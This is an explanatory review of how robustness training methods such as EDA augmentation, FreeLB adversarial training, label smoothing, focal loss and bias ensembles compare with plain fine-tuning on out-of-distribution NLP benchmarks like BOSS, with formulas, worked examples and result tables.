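# Robustness methods compared with plain fine-tuning on out-of-distribution language benchmarks

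## Fine-tuning, distribution shift and what a robustness method must beat

In natural language processing, out-of-distribution robustness is a model's ability to stay accurate on text that differs from its training data. Researchers have proposed many training methods to improve it, and they usually compare each new method with plain fine-tuning, which trains the same pretrained model on the same labelled examples without any robustness technique. Plain fine-tuning has proved hard to beat, and researchers still disagree about why.

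A language model is first pretrained on a very large body of unlabelled text, where it learns to predict hidden words or the words that come next. BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used pretrained models, are encoders, which turn a text into a set of numbers that a classifier can use. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller set of examples that people have labelled for one task, such as product reviews marked positive or negative. The pretrained model is called the backbone of the finished classifier.

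Fine-tuning is still useful now that large chatbots exist. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compared fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard classification benchmarks. The small encoders matched or exceeded the large models in accuracy, responded faster and cost substantially less. Stronger chatbots have appeared since, so the accuracy result may be more out of date than the cost result.

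Fine-tuned encoders do worse when the test data change. Gupta, Giri and Talur (2026), in *From Confusion to Clarity*, sorted products from the retailer Flipkart into 351 categories. On clean data, a fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 81.7 on macro F1, which weights every category equally. Their own pipeline, which prompts a large language model without changing its weights, scored 76.7. When they altered the test text in nine ways, RoBERTa lost 9.0 points on average and the pipeline lost 5.0. Robustness methods are meant to reduce such losses while keeping fine-tuning's advantage on clean data.

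### The plain objective

Suppose there are n training examples, each a text xᵢ with its correct label yᵢ. A model f makes a prediction f(xᵢ), and a loss function ℓ measures how wrong the prediction is. Plain fine-tuning adjusts the model to make the average loss as small as possible:

(1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) gives this as the standard form of empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the name that many papers use for plain fine-tuning. A developer wants a low expected loss over the whole distribution P from which the examples came, and the average training loss is a reasonable estimate of that when there are enough independent examples. But the formula doesn't refer to any other distribution. Two models can have the same average training loss and behave quite differently on text from elsewhere, and the objective gives no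 reason to prefer one to the other.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a simple example. A cause X₁ produces an outcome Y, with noise of variance σ², and Y produces a by-product X₂, with noise of variance 1. The best least-squares prediction of Y from both variables gives X₁ a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1). If σ² is 10, X₂ gets a weight of about 0.91. These weights are correct for this data because X₂ predicts Y more closely than X₁ does, and more data of the same kind would not change them much. But if X₂ is fixed at one million in a new setting, regardless of Y, the prediction is off by roughly 900,000, while a prediction from X₁ alone is as accurate as before.

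### In-distribution and out-of-distribution

A company might train a classifier on 50,000 reviews of kitchen appliances and hold back another 5,000 for testing. Those 5,000 are in-distribution (ID) test data because they come from the same source as the training reviews. If the company then runs the classifier on tweets about the same appliances, the tweets are out-of-distribution (OOD). The labels are still positive and negative, but the language changes from sentences like "Stopped heating after a week, returning it" to ones like "this kettle is sick".

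Yang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classification*, define data as OOD when the training and test distributions differ. Almost any two datasets meet this condition. In practice, the term means that the test text has a different origin, without specifying how different the text is. The difference can be large. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, fine-tuned T5-base, a mid-sized pretrained model, on Amazon reviews. It classified 90.94% of held-out Amazon reviews correctly and 49.90% of tweets.

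### Five tasks

Most of the evidence comes from five tasks. In sentiment analysis, the model classifies the opinion in a text as positive, negative or sometimes neutral. In toxicity detection, it classifies whether a comment is abusive or hateful. In natural language inference (NLI), it is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral about it. For example, "A man is playing guitar on stage" entails "A man is making music", contradicts "The stage is empty" and is neutral about "The man is famous". In entity recognition, the model finds the names in a text and labels each as a person, place, organisation or other type. In extractive question answering, it picks out the words in a passage that answer a given question.

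### Three ways for text to shift

*A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) brings together research on domain shift, dataset biases and adversarial attacks, three areas that had developed largely separately.

Distribution shift usually comes from a change of domain, where topics, vocabulary and style vary between sources without adversarial intent. The sources may differ in genre, such as short expert film reviews and long amateur ones, or cover different sub-populations of one genre, such as reviews of American and Chinese restaurants. Training on mixed genres does not remove the problem. MultiNLI, a common training set for inference, draws on ten genres, but the survey reports that large pretrained models generalise poorly from it to SNLI, whose premises are image captions. The size of the drop depends on the model. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025),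 in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned the 30-billion-parameter OPT model on 128 MultiNLI examples and measured 89.0% on MultiNLI and 86.8% on SNLI, although the SNLI results varied widely across three runs.

A shortcut, by contrast, is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Yang and colleagues give the example "Jonny's movies are great", where "great" expresses the sentiment and "Jonny" only appears alongside it. Inference datasets have well-documented shortcuts. Annotators often write a contradictory hypothesis by negating the premise, so words like "no" and "never" predict contradiction. Word overlap between the two sentences predicts entailment. Like X₂ in the arithmetic above, these features are useful only while they remain correlated with the label. The test set HANS deliberately breaks the link between overlap and entailment, using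 template sentences that share most of their words with the premise but do not follow from it. In question answering, a model can answer a "when" question by finding a date, but this can fail if the passage contains two.

Other text is deliberately made difficult to cause errors. An attack may swap letters ("plcae" for "place"), substitute synonyms, paraphrase the sentence or append a nonsense phrase. Some attacks require access to the model's internal gradients, while others use only its predictions. People can also produce difficult examples themselves, as in the inference dataset ANLI, which grew over several rounds as its makers looked for examples that fooled current models. Researchers often report an attack success rate, the share of test examples that the attack can turn into errors, which does not translate directly into accuracy on an ordinary test set. The survey also warns that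 attacked text can be so unnatural that performance on it is a poor guide to everyday use.

All three lines of work normally assume that the input changes while the rule connecting it to the correct label stays fixed. Small edits can violate this assumption. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a speaker thanks "my mother, Anna, Smith and John", which makes four people. Removing the first comma makes it three, so the correct answer to "does the speaker thank four people?" changes from yes to no.

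Text from a new source can contain the same shortcuts as the training data, so a good OOD score does not show that a model is free of them. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) studied this in extractive question answering in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* They split test questions into those that a known shortcut can solve and those that it cannot, and measured reliance on the shortcut as the relative drop in accuracy between the two groups. A model trained on SQuAD, the usual training set, had an average drop of 3.17%. The same backbone trained on TriviaQA, which other researchers use as an OOD test for SQuAD models, had a drop of 15.28%. A SQuAD model may therefore do well on TriviaQA partly because its shortcuts still work there.

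### One training source or several

In single-source training, the model gets one dataset for the task, with no record of which domain each example belongs to. In multi-source training, it gets several datasets for the same task, or one dataset with a domain label on every example. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe multi-source training as the standard setting for research on domain generalisation, where a model is trained on labelled data from several domains and tested on one that was absent from training. They point out that any method has to assume something stays constant across domains, because the test domain is unseen. The method can look for what stays constant only in the training domains.

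Several well-known robustness methods depend on domain labels, and with only one domain they reduce to plain fine-tuning. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) gives more weight to domains where the model's error is larger. CORAL pushes the model towards features whose means and covariances match across domains. Invariant risk minimisation, proposed by Arjovsky and colleagues, is designed to learn a representation on which a single classifier is optimal in every domain. With one domain, group DRO has only that domain to weight, CORAL has no second set of features to match, and invariant risk minimisation only requires a classifier that minimises the average training loss.

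The two main benchmark suites, BOSS (Yuan and colleagues) and GLUE-X (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), give the model one training set per task and then test it on data from other sources. Methods that use domain labels cannot be applied in their normal form in this setup, so a disappointing result for robustness methods on these suites is weak evidence about methods of that kind.

Sometimes a dataset's group labels once existed but were discarded. Arjovsky and colleagues mention a collection of handwritten digits that originally kept different writers apart. The popular later version, MNIST, shuffled them together and lost the information about what stays stable from writer to writer. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) describes methods that try to recover group information by training a model to guess each example's group, then running group DRO on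 the guesses. These methods work on a single dataset without group labels, but they require an extra model whose mistakes affect the final one.

### Four views of the comparison

Minimising average training loss does not discourage a model from using shortcuts, so a method that does ought to help. It might add examples in which the shortcut fails, or penalise a model whose output changes under tiny edits to the input. *AutoTail-BSFGM* (2026), which fine-tunes models to classify Chinese scholarly texts, cites two robustness methods, FreeLB and SMART, as having improved both robustness and generalisation in language understanding. Whether such a method helps depends on whether its designer has guessed correctly what will change between training and use.

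Others hold that plain fine-tuning is hard to beat in a fair comparison. Their best-known precedent comes from image classification, where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks to compare nine algorithms on seven datasets and found that carefully implemented ERM performed as well as the state of the art. *AutoTail-BSFGM* proposes a method of its own for text, but similarly observes that pretrained encoders are now so strong that many apparent gains vanish against a baseline with the same encoder. Its own comparison therefore holds the encoder, training budget and random seeds fixed. Any robustness method should beat plain fine-tuning under roughly these conditions, because otherwise a better backbone or more tuning could explain the gain.

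A more conditional position is that robustness methods work only on the shifts they suit. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* notes that a method designed for one type of OOD data sometimes helps with another type and sometimes hurts. For instance, removing training examples that contain superficial patterns can improve results on tests for dataset bias but worsen them on new domains, because the removed examples also contained useful knowledge. Plain fine-tuning can also succeed on one shift and fail on another. When Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the 30-billion-parameter OPT on SNLI examples, it reached 86.0% on MultiNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs with scrambled words, where guessing would give 50%. On this view, an average over many test sets can hide real gains and losses that cancel out.

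Finally, the method may matter less than the backbone and the training data. Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned ModernBERT, a newer encoder, on the same Flipkart data. It lost 17.0 points under the nine alterations, compared with 9.0 for RoBERTa. The amount of training data had a larger effect, with RoBERTa's score on clean text falling from 81.7 to 31.8 when it was trained on a tenth of the examples. On this view, robustness methods may help a little, but the same effort might help more if it went into choosing a model or collecting more varied examples.

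## The case for changing the data or the loss: augmentation, adversarial training and bias ensembles

A developer who expects the test text to differ from the training text can change the training examples or the loss. Yuan and colleagues tested five such methods on BOSS, choosing them to represent categories from an earlier survey, *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021), which sorted robustness methods by where they intervene. They used EDA and FreeLB for changes to the data, label smoothing and focal loss for changes to the training procedure, and bias ensembles for methods that build in prior knowledge of a shortcut. They left out causal intervention, another category in the survey, because researchers typically use it when labelled data are scarce.

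Not all of these methods were designed with distribution shift in mind. Label smoothing and focal loss began in image recognition. All of the first tests of EDA, and nearly all of those of FreeLB, used held-out data from the same sources as the training data. Only the bias ensembles were introduced with a full set of tests on shifted data. For the other four methods, the case for better OOD accuracy rests mainly on arguments about how they affect the model. The gains first reported for these four methods date from 2015 to 2019, and some came from much weaker models than those in BOSS.

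### Editing the words: EDA

*EDA* ("easy data augmentation"; Wei and Zou, 2019) proposed enlarging the training set with edited copies of its sentences, each keeping the original's label. The method needs little more than a synonym dictionary and a random number generator. To make a copy, a program picks one of four edits at random. Wei and Zou illustrate the edits on the sentence "A sad, superior human comedy played out on the back roads of life."

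| Edit | Rule | Edited sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym replacement | Replace n words with synonyms | A lamentable, superior human comedy played out on the backward road of life. |
| Random insertion | Insert a synonym of some word at a random position, n times | A sad, superior human comedy played out on funniness the back roads of life. |
| Random swap | Exchange the positions of two words, n times | A sad, superior human comedy played out on roads back the of life. |
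| Random deletion | Delete each word with probability p | A sad, superior human out on the roads of life. |

Longer sentences get more edits because they can take more changes before their label changes. A sentence of l words gets n = αl edits, so a 20-word sentence gets two at α = 0.1. For deletion, each word is removed with probability p = α. Wei and Zou recommend α = 0.1 and four copies of each sentence when there are 5,000 or more training examples, and α = 0.05 and sixteen copies when there are only 500. The deletion example in the table removes three of 13 words, which is more than usual.

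The argument for EDA is that a classifier with few training examples can fit their exact wording. If it is also trained on copies of each sentence with a word missing or replaced, it has to rely on more of the words. It should then do better on text from sources where people phrase things differently or write carelessly.

Wei and Zou (2019) found that the method improved the convolutional and recurrent networks they tested, none of which was a pretrained language model. Across five classification datasets, average accuracy rose from 76.9% to 79.9% with 500 training examples and from 87.8% to 88.6% with the full datasets. They warned that pretrained models, which include every backbone in BOSS, might gain little. They cited a study that found a negligible improvement with ULMFiT, an early pretrained language model, and expected the same of BERT.

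The method also depends on the edits preserving the label. To check this, Wei and Zou trained a recurrent network, without augmentation, to classify statements as pros or cons. They then plotted its internal representations of edited test sentences, and most were close to those of the original sentences. This evidence is indirect, because a network insensitive to the deletion of "not" would also place the two versions close together. With heavier editing, the gain from swapping declined once α reached 0.3, and deletion at high α severely reduced accuracy.

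Random edits are especially likely to make inference labels wrong. For example, the premise "A man is playing guitar on stage" entails the hypothesis "The stage is not empty". Random deletion can remove "not", so that the hypothesis contradicts the premise but the pair is still labeled "entailment". Similarly, "The dog chased the cat" entails itself, but a single swap can turn the hypothesis into "The cat chased the dog", which does not follow. A model trained on enough pairs like this learns to disregard word order, which decides the answer for some pairs in both HANS and PAWS. An edit that changes the correct label is harmless, and can even be useful, if someone updates the label too, as in counterfactual augmentation, but EDA has no such step. Other text perturbations have the same problem. Wang and colleagues cite an examination of several in which a significant portion of the edited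 examples either no longer matched their original label or left human raters in disagreement.

Later researchers have tried to make the edits safer. Karimi, Rossi and Prati (2021), in *AEDA*, argued that deletion loses information and so misleads the network. They inserted only punctuation marks, which keeps all the words in their original order, and their method beat EDA on all five classification datasets they tried. Choi and Kim (2024), in *Adverb Is the Key*, delete only adverbs, reasoning that these play a subsidiary role in a sentence, and they tested the rule on inference as well as classification. But "never" is an adverb, so the rule can still reverse a label unless the program makes exceptions. *Random Text Perturbations Work, but not Always* (2022) tested five random edits on three neural classifiers and found that they could help or hurt, depending on whether the classifier had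 enough original examples to train on.

Even when EDA's edits keep the labels correct, they leave most shortcuts in place. At α = 0.1, random deletion leaves the word "no" in a hypothesis nine times out of ten, and the other three edits rarely remove it. Most of the copies therefore preserve the correlation between "no" and contradiction. EDA suits tests that change the wording better than tests in which a shortcut stops working.

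### Disturbing the embeddings: FreeLB

Editing words safely is hard because the effect of a word depends on its context. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, avoided this difficulty by changing the embeddings instead, which are the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent each word or word fragment. FreeLB is a form of adversarial training that searches for a small disturbance to these numbers that raises the model's loss as much as possible, and trains the model to give the right answer anyway.

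Write X for the embeddings of a text, y for its label, θ for the model's weights, L for the loss and δ for the disturbance. Standard adversarial training looks for the weights that solve

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(X + δ), y) ]

where E is the average over the data. The inner part finds the worst disturbance whose overall size is at most ε. The outer part adjusts the weights so that the loss is small even there. If ε is zero, this is plain fine-tuning.

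Solving the inner part exactly is impractical for a large network, so FreeLB approximates it in K small steps. For each batch of training examples, it proceeds as follows:

1. Start from a small random δ.
2. Run the model on X + δ and work out how the loss would change with the weights and how it would change with δ. A single backward pass through the network supplies nearly all of both calculations.
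3. Add 1/K of the gradient for the weights to a running total, without changing the weights yet.
4. Move δ a fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If δ is now longer than ε, shrink it back to length ε.
5. After K rounds of steps 2 to 4, update the weights once, using the running total.

The shrinking in step 4 is the projection. If ε is 0.10 and a move leaves δ with a length of 0.12, the algorithm multiplies δ by 0.10/0.12, or about 0.83, which keeps its direction the same.

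An older algorithm, projected gradient descent (PGD), also takes K steps to find a harmful disturbance, but then trains only on the last one. FreeLB keeps the gradients from every step, which takes almost no extra computation, and so trains on K versions of each text at different distances from the original. The effect is like using a batch K times as large, hence the name "free large-batch". FreeLB adds little computation compared with other adversarial training, but it needs K forward and backward passes per update where plain fine-tuning needs one, an overhead that Zhu and colleagues call significant.

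Fine-tuning often uses dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units on each pass, so each of the K attack steps would otherwise be computed on a slightly different network. Zhu and colleagues kept the same selection for all K steps, which raised RoBERTa-large's median score on RTE, a small inference dataset, from 87.1 to 88.1.

The gains first reported were small on average. On GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, FreeLB raised BERT-base's overall score from 78.3 to 79.4. RoBERTa-large's score rose from 88.5 to 88.8 with an ensemble of seven FreeLB models per task. Individual RoBERTa-large models gained most on small datasets. On CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical with about 8,500 training examples, the median over five seeds rose from 67.6 to 71.1. On MultiNLI, which has 393,000 training pairs, the median was 90.6, against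 a published 90.2 for plain fine-tuning. Any gain was notable because adversarial training had lowered image classifiers' accuracy on ordinary test images, by as much as 15% on ImageNet.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how much the loss could rise under the worst small disturbance they could find around each text. On CoLA, the median maximum increase was 0.00061 after plain fine-tuning and 0.00014 after FreeLB. So FreeLB does make a model's behaviour steadier around a text, as it was designed to.

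Whether FreeLB helps on OOD text depends on how far that text is from the training data. A synonym or a misspelling may be only a small change in the embeddings, but it is much less clear that a tweet lies within ε of any Amazon review. The objective also doesn't target shortcuts. If a hypothesis contains "no" and is labelled "contradiction", small perturbations keep the embedding of "no" close to the original and leave the label unchanged. FreeLB stops the model from reacting sharply to such small changes, but the model can still learn to predict "contradiction" from "no" without doing so.

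### Changing how the loss scores a prediction: label smoothing and focal loss

Label smoothing and focal loss change the loss but not the training text. If a classifier gives the correct label probability p, the usual loss is −ln p. This keeps falling as p approaches 1, so training still rewards more confidence in answers that are already right.

Label smoothing takes that reward away. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) proposed it for image classification, arguing that a model that learns to put its full probability on every training label may overfit and become less able to adapt. The remedy is a softer target. With C possible labels and a smoothing parameter s, the target probability for label k is

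q(k) = (1 − s) · 1[k = y] + s/C

where 1[k = y] equals 1 for the correct label and 0 for every other label. The loss becomes −Σₖ q(k) · log p(k). With three labels and s = 0.1, the target is 0.933 for the correct label and 0.033 for each of the others. A model that predicts exactly these probabilities has a loss of 0.29. A model that predicts 0.999 for the correct label, and splits the rest evenly, has a loss of 0.51. Under the usual loss the order is reversed: the first model scores 0.069 and the second 0.001.

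On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and s = 0.1, label smoothing lowered the error rate by about 0.2 percentage points. Smoothing could also help a model transfer to OOD text if extreme confidence comes partly from fitting quirks of the training set. However, the smoothed target depends only on the label, so it is the same whether the model predicts "contradiction" by comparing the two sentences or by detecting the word "never". Smoothing therefore limits the model's confidence but provides no information about which features are reliable.

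Focal loss came from object detection. A program that looks for objects in an image may examine about 100,000 locations, nearly all of them background. Each easy background location adds a little loss, and together they can swamp the few locations that matter. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, reduced the loss on examples that the model already gets right:

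FL(p) = −(1 − p)^γ · log p

When γ = 0, focal loss is the same as the usual loss. Lin and colleagues found that γ = 2 worked best. With γ = 2, an example whose correct label is given probability 0.9 has its loss multiplied by (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, so it falls from 0.105 to about 0.001. An example given probability 0.1 keeps 81% of its loss, which falls from 2.30 to 1.87. The hard example therefore counts about 1,770 times as much as the easy one, compared with about 22 times under the usual loss. On COCO, a standard detection benchmark, focal loss raised average precision from 31.1 to 34.0.

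One argument for using focal loss on language data is that shortcuts make examples easy. If many contradictions in an inference dataset contain a negation word, a model soon predicts those pairs with confidence. Focal loss then gives them less weight, so training concentrates on the pairs where the shortcut fails. Wang and colleagues describe a family of robustness methods that give more weight to hard or under-represented examples for much the same reason.

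However, examples can be hard for other reasons, such as a wrong label. If an annotator has marked a glowing review as negative, a good model gives "negative" a probability of perhaps 0.1, and focal loss keeps most of the penalty for disagreeing with the annotator. Lin and colleagues point out that focal loss does the opposite of a robust loss, which gives less weight to examples with large errors because they may be outliers. BOSS also differs from the setting focal loss was designed for, because Yuan and colleagues balanced the Amazon training set at 10,000 reviews per class. No class is rare, so any benefit there has to come from the extra weight on hard examples.

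### Training alongside a model of the shortcut: bias ensembles

None of the methods so far uses knowledge of what the shortcut is. For some datasets the shortcut is known, and Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) used that knowledge in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*. They first trained a bias-only model, a simple model whose only input is the shortcut. For MultiNLI, this was a linear classifier with five measures of word overlap, such as whether every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. They then trained the main model on the full text, computing the loss from the two models' combined prediction. At test time they used only the main model.

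In the simplest version, the bias product, the combination is a multiplication. If the main model gives label k a probability p(k) and the bias-only model gives it b(k), the combined probability is

p(k) · b(k) / Σⱼ p(j) · b(j)

Suppose the main model gives the true label a probability of 0.5 and the bias-only model gives it 0.9, with the rest split evenly over two other labels. The products are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for the true label and 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125 for each of the others. They add up to 0.475, so the combined probability of the true label is 0.45/0.475, or about 0.947. The loss is about 0.05, compared with 0.69 for the main model alone. The gradient on the main model's score for the true label also shrinks, from 0.5 to about 0.05, so the main model learns little from an example whose label the shortcut already predicts.

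When the shortcut is misleading, the bias-only model might give 0.9 to a wrong label and 0.05 to each of the other two. The combined probability of the true label is then only 0.095, and the loss rises to 2.35. To lower the loss, the main model has to learn to use evidence elsewhere in the text that outweighs the shortcut.

There is a probabilistic reason for multiplying. If the shortcut features and the rest of the text are independent once the label is known, Bayes' rule gives

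P(label | text) ∝ P(label | rest of text) · P(label | shortcut) / P(label)

When all labels are equally common, the last term makes no difference. The bias-only model accounts for the shortcut's contribution to the prediction, so training the product of the two models pushes the main model towards P(label | rest of text), the part a developer wants to keep.

The independence assumption often fails. In one experiment, Clark and colleagues added a token to each MultiNLI hypothesis that usually gave away the label, along with a marker that showed whether the token was reliable. The bias-only model saw only the token. When the marker showed that the token was random, the main model learned to cancel out the bias-only model's contribution. It assigned an average probability of 22.5% to the label the token indicated, while an unbiased model would have assigned 33%. The main model was therefore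 biased against that label when used alone at test time.

Clark and colleagues therefore trained the main model to learn how much weight to give the bias-only model for each text. In the same experiment, accuracy on data with random tokens was 63.2% with no correction, 71.9% with the bias product and 75.8% with the learned weight. On real datasets the learned weight tended to fall close to zero, which switches the correction off, so they added a penalty to discourage this. The table gives their results on three language tests. In each cell, the first score is for the shifted test set and the second is for ordinary test data from the training source.

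| Shifted test set | No correction | Bias product | Learned weight with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, with BERT (accuracy) | 62.4 / 84.2 | 67.9 / 83.0 | 66.2 / 84.0 |
| SQuAD passages with a distracting sentence added (F1) | 42.5 / 80.6 | 47.2 / 78.6 | 51.8 / 75.9 |
| TriviaQA questions about locations, none of them in training (exact match) | 41.2 / 59.3 | 44.4 / 60.0 | 47.8 / 57.7 |

These gains are large, and they were measured on shifted data. The largest in the paper was in answering questions about images, where the learned weight and penalty raised accuracy from 39.2% to 52.1%. The bias product alone reached only 39.9%.

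The best figures are probably optimistic, however. Clark and colleagues had no suitable validation data with a similar shift, so they chose the strength of the penalty on the test sets, which they call an important caveat. For SQuAD, they also tailored the bias-only model to the way the distracting sentences had been written. With a more generic bias-only model, the score falls from the 51.8 in the table to 48.3. On HANS, a simpler correction, which weights each example by one minus the probability that the bias-only model assigns to the true label, did better than either ensemble. It reached 69.2%, although scores in this setting varied a lot between runs.

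The method also effectively shrinks the training set, as Clark and colleagues acknowledge, because examples solvable with the shortcut contribute little to training (see the calculation above). The main model would have learned something useful from some of those examples. Accuracy on data from the training source usually falls, and OOD accuracy can fall too if the shortcut still works in the new data, as some SQuAD shortcuts seem to on TriviaQA.

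Bias ensembles also require someone to know the shortcut in advance. Word overlap is an obvious candidate when the test is HANS, but it is hard to say what input the bias-only model should get when a model trained on Amazon reviews has to classify tweets. Yuan and colleagues marked bias ensembles as not applicable to entity recognition and question answering, although Clark and colleagues had used them for question answering by treating the answer's first and last words as two separate classification problems.

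### What each method assumes

The five methods differ in what they need to stay the same between training and test.

| Method | What has to stay the same between training and test | A shift that breaks the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| EDA | The label, when a few words are replaced, inserted, swapped or deleted | Tests where one word or the word order decides the answer, as in HANS |
| FreeLB | The label, within a small distance of each training text's embeddings, with test texts lying about that close | A new topic, genre or vocabulary that puts the test texts far from any training text |
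| Label smoothing | The features that predict the label, so that only the model's confidence needs correcting | A shortcut that no longer predicts the label |
| Focal loss | The kind of example that is hard, with hard training examples correctly labelled | Test text that is hard for new reasons, or training labels with many errors |
| Bias ensembles | The relation between the label and everything except the known shortcut | A different shortcut that nobody has modelled, or new data where the known shortcut still helps |

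## The case for plain fine-tuning: results on BOSS and GLUE-X

On BOSS, Yuan and colleagues compared plain fine-tuning with EDA, FreeLB, label smoothing, focal loss and bias ensembles, using the same training data and pretrained models. None of the five methods consistently beat plain fine-tuning, although there is a plausible argument that each should improve OOD accuracy. GLUE-X, which people also cite for this result, is better evidence of how much performance drops on new text after plain fine-tuning than of whether other methods reduce that drop.

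### The design of BOSS

Before BOSS, researchers mostly chose their own tests. Yuan and colleagues list 25 earlier works on the five tasks, whose test sets only partly overlap. For inference models trained on MultiNLI, one work used ANLI and HANS as the shifted data, while another used SNLI and SciTail. Gains measured on different test sets are hard to compare, and Yuan and colleagues also considered many of the shifts too easy to be informative.

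BOSS has one training set and three OOD test sets for each task.

| Task | Training set | OOD test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | Amazon reviews | DynaSent (sentences collected to challenge models), SemEval (tweets), SST (film reviews) |
| Toxicity detection | Civil Comments (online comments) | AdvCivil (comments altered by an attack), Implicit Hate (tweets), ToxiGen (machine-written text) |
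| Inference | MultiNLI | ANLI (examples written to fool models), ContractNLI (contracts), WANLI (examples written by a model and revised by people) |
| Entity recognition | Few-NERD (Wikipedia) | CoNLL (Reuters news), E-NER (legal text), WNUT (social media) |
| Question answering | SQuAD (Wikipedia) | AdvQA (questions written to fool models), NewsQA (CNN articles), SearchQA (quiz questions with search results) |

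To choose the OOD sets, Yuan and colleagues discarded candidates that shared a source with the training set or another candidate, or whose sentence embeddings were too similar. From the rest, they kept the three on which a plainly fine-tuned model did worst.

BOSS exempts AdvCivil, AdvQA and WANLI from its similarity rule. These sets were deliberately built from the training data, either by other researchers or for BOSS itself. On a scale where 100 means identical, AdvCivil scores 95 for similarity to Civil Comments, and AdvQA scores 96 for similarity to SQuAD. The three sets differ from the training data mainly in difficulty, while ContractNLI and E-NER differ in subject and style.

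BOSS was built from the hardest sets, so it leaves out milder shifts. It excludes SQuAD Shifts, which applies SQuAD's construction method to new sources such as Reddit posts and newspaper articles, because a SQuAD model scored 89.0 on it. A developer who expects a shift of that size learns little from BOSS.

The selection also put plain fine-tuning at a slight disadvantage, because Yuan and colleagues chose the sets using the same plain scores they later compared with the robustness methods. If a plain fine-tuning run happened to do badly on a candidate set, that set was more likely to enter BOSS, and another method would then tend to look better on it. The bias is probably small, since most of the drops were far larger than ordinary variation between runs.

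### The scores

Yuan and colleagues used T5-base for four of the tasks. For entity recognition they used DeBERTa-base, an encoder, because T5 did poorly on that task. In the table, bold marks a score above plain fine-tuning, and a dash marks a method they considered inapplicable to the task.

| Test set | Plain | EDA | FreeLB | Focal loss | Label smoothing | Bias ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
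| Amazon (ID) | 90.94 | **91.66** | **91.39** | **91.02** | 90.19 | 50.72 |
| DynaSent | 47.38 | 46.39 | **47.94** | 46.20 | 47.31 | 41.83 |
| SemEval | 49.90 | 48.02 | 47.88 | **50.11** | 46.35 | **54.98** |
| SST | 75.16 | **75.82** | **76.66** | **76.76** | **76.19** | 63.36 |
| Civil Comments (ID) | 87.15 | 87.15 | 85.63 | 87.10 | 86.65 | 82.99 |
| AdvCivil | 57.47 | 57.47 | **63.55** | **57.72** | **57.84** | 47.02 |
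| Implicit Hate | 63.77 | 63.77 | 62.22 | 62.29 | 62.66 | 61.05 |
| ToxiGen | 68.83 | 68.83 | 67.98 | 67.66 | 67.98 | 65.32 |
| MultiNLI (ID) | 89.40 | 65.57 | **89.83** | 89.17 | **89.68** | 77.67 |
| ANLI | 36.19 | 34.50 | 36.13 | **36.53** | **36.50** | 35.16 |
| ContractNLI | 37.06 | **46.25** | **40.94** | **39.26** | **39.36** | 17.79 |
| WANLI | 63.32 | 46.40 | **63.58** | 63.32 | 62.86 | 17.79 |
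| Few-NERD (ID) | 79.89 | – | **80.08** | 79.30 | 79.66 | – |
| CoNLL | 69.10 | – | 66.66 | 61.04 | 68.81 | – |
| E-NER | 48.01 | – | **50.84** | **50.49** | **48.04** | – |
| WNUT | 45.45 | – | **47.77** | **45.51** | **47.21** | – |
| SQuAD (ID) | 93.14 | – | **93.51** | 92.97 | **93.32** | – |
| AdvQA | 51.19 | – | 51.07 | 50.64 | 50.93 | – |
| NewsQA | 63.77 | – | **65.03** | **63.96** | **63.97** | – |
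| SearchQA | 37.47 | – | **39.57** | 36.03 | 34.51 | – |

The figures below are new calculations from the table by Yuan and colleagues, who do not average these scores. Each change is the method's score minus plain fine-tuning's score, in points, and every test set counts equally.

| Method | OOD sets | Sets above plain | Average OOD change | Median OOD change | Average ID change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
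| FreeLB | 15 | 9 | +0.92 | +0.56 | −0.02 |
| Label smoothing | 15 | 7 | −0.24 | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Focal loss | 15 | 8 | −0.44 | +0.06 | −0.19 |
| EDA | 9 | 2 | −1.29 | 0.00 | −7.70 |
| Bias ensemble | 9 | 1 | −10.53 | −5.55 | −18.70 |

Plain fine-tuning averages 88.1 on the five ID sets and 54.3 on the fifteen OOD sets, a gap of about 34 points. FreeLB, the best of the five methods, recovers less than one of those points. No method raised the score on all three OOD sets for any task, although focal loss came close on natural language inference, with two gains and a tie.

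Yuan and colleagues concluded that plain fine-tuning remains a strong baseline and that the robustness methods help only on particular datasets. In the abstract of the NeurIPS version, they likewise report no significant improvement over plain fine-tuning.

### FreeLB's small gain

FreeLB is the only method with a positive average gain, but 72% of its total net gain comes from two test sets, AdvCivil (6.1 points) and ContractNLI (3.9 points). Its average gain on the other thirteen sets is 0.29 points. FreeLB won on nine of the fifteen sets, which is not strong evidence, since a fair coin gives at least nine heads in fifteen tosses about 30% of the time.

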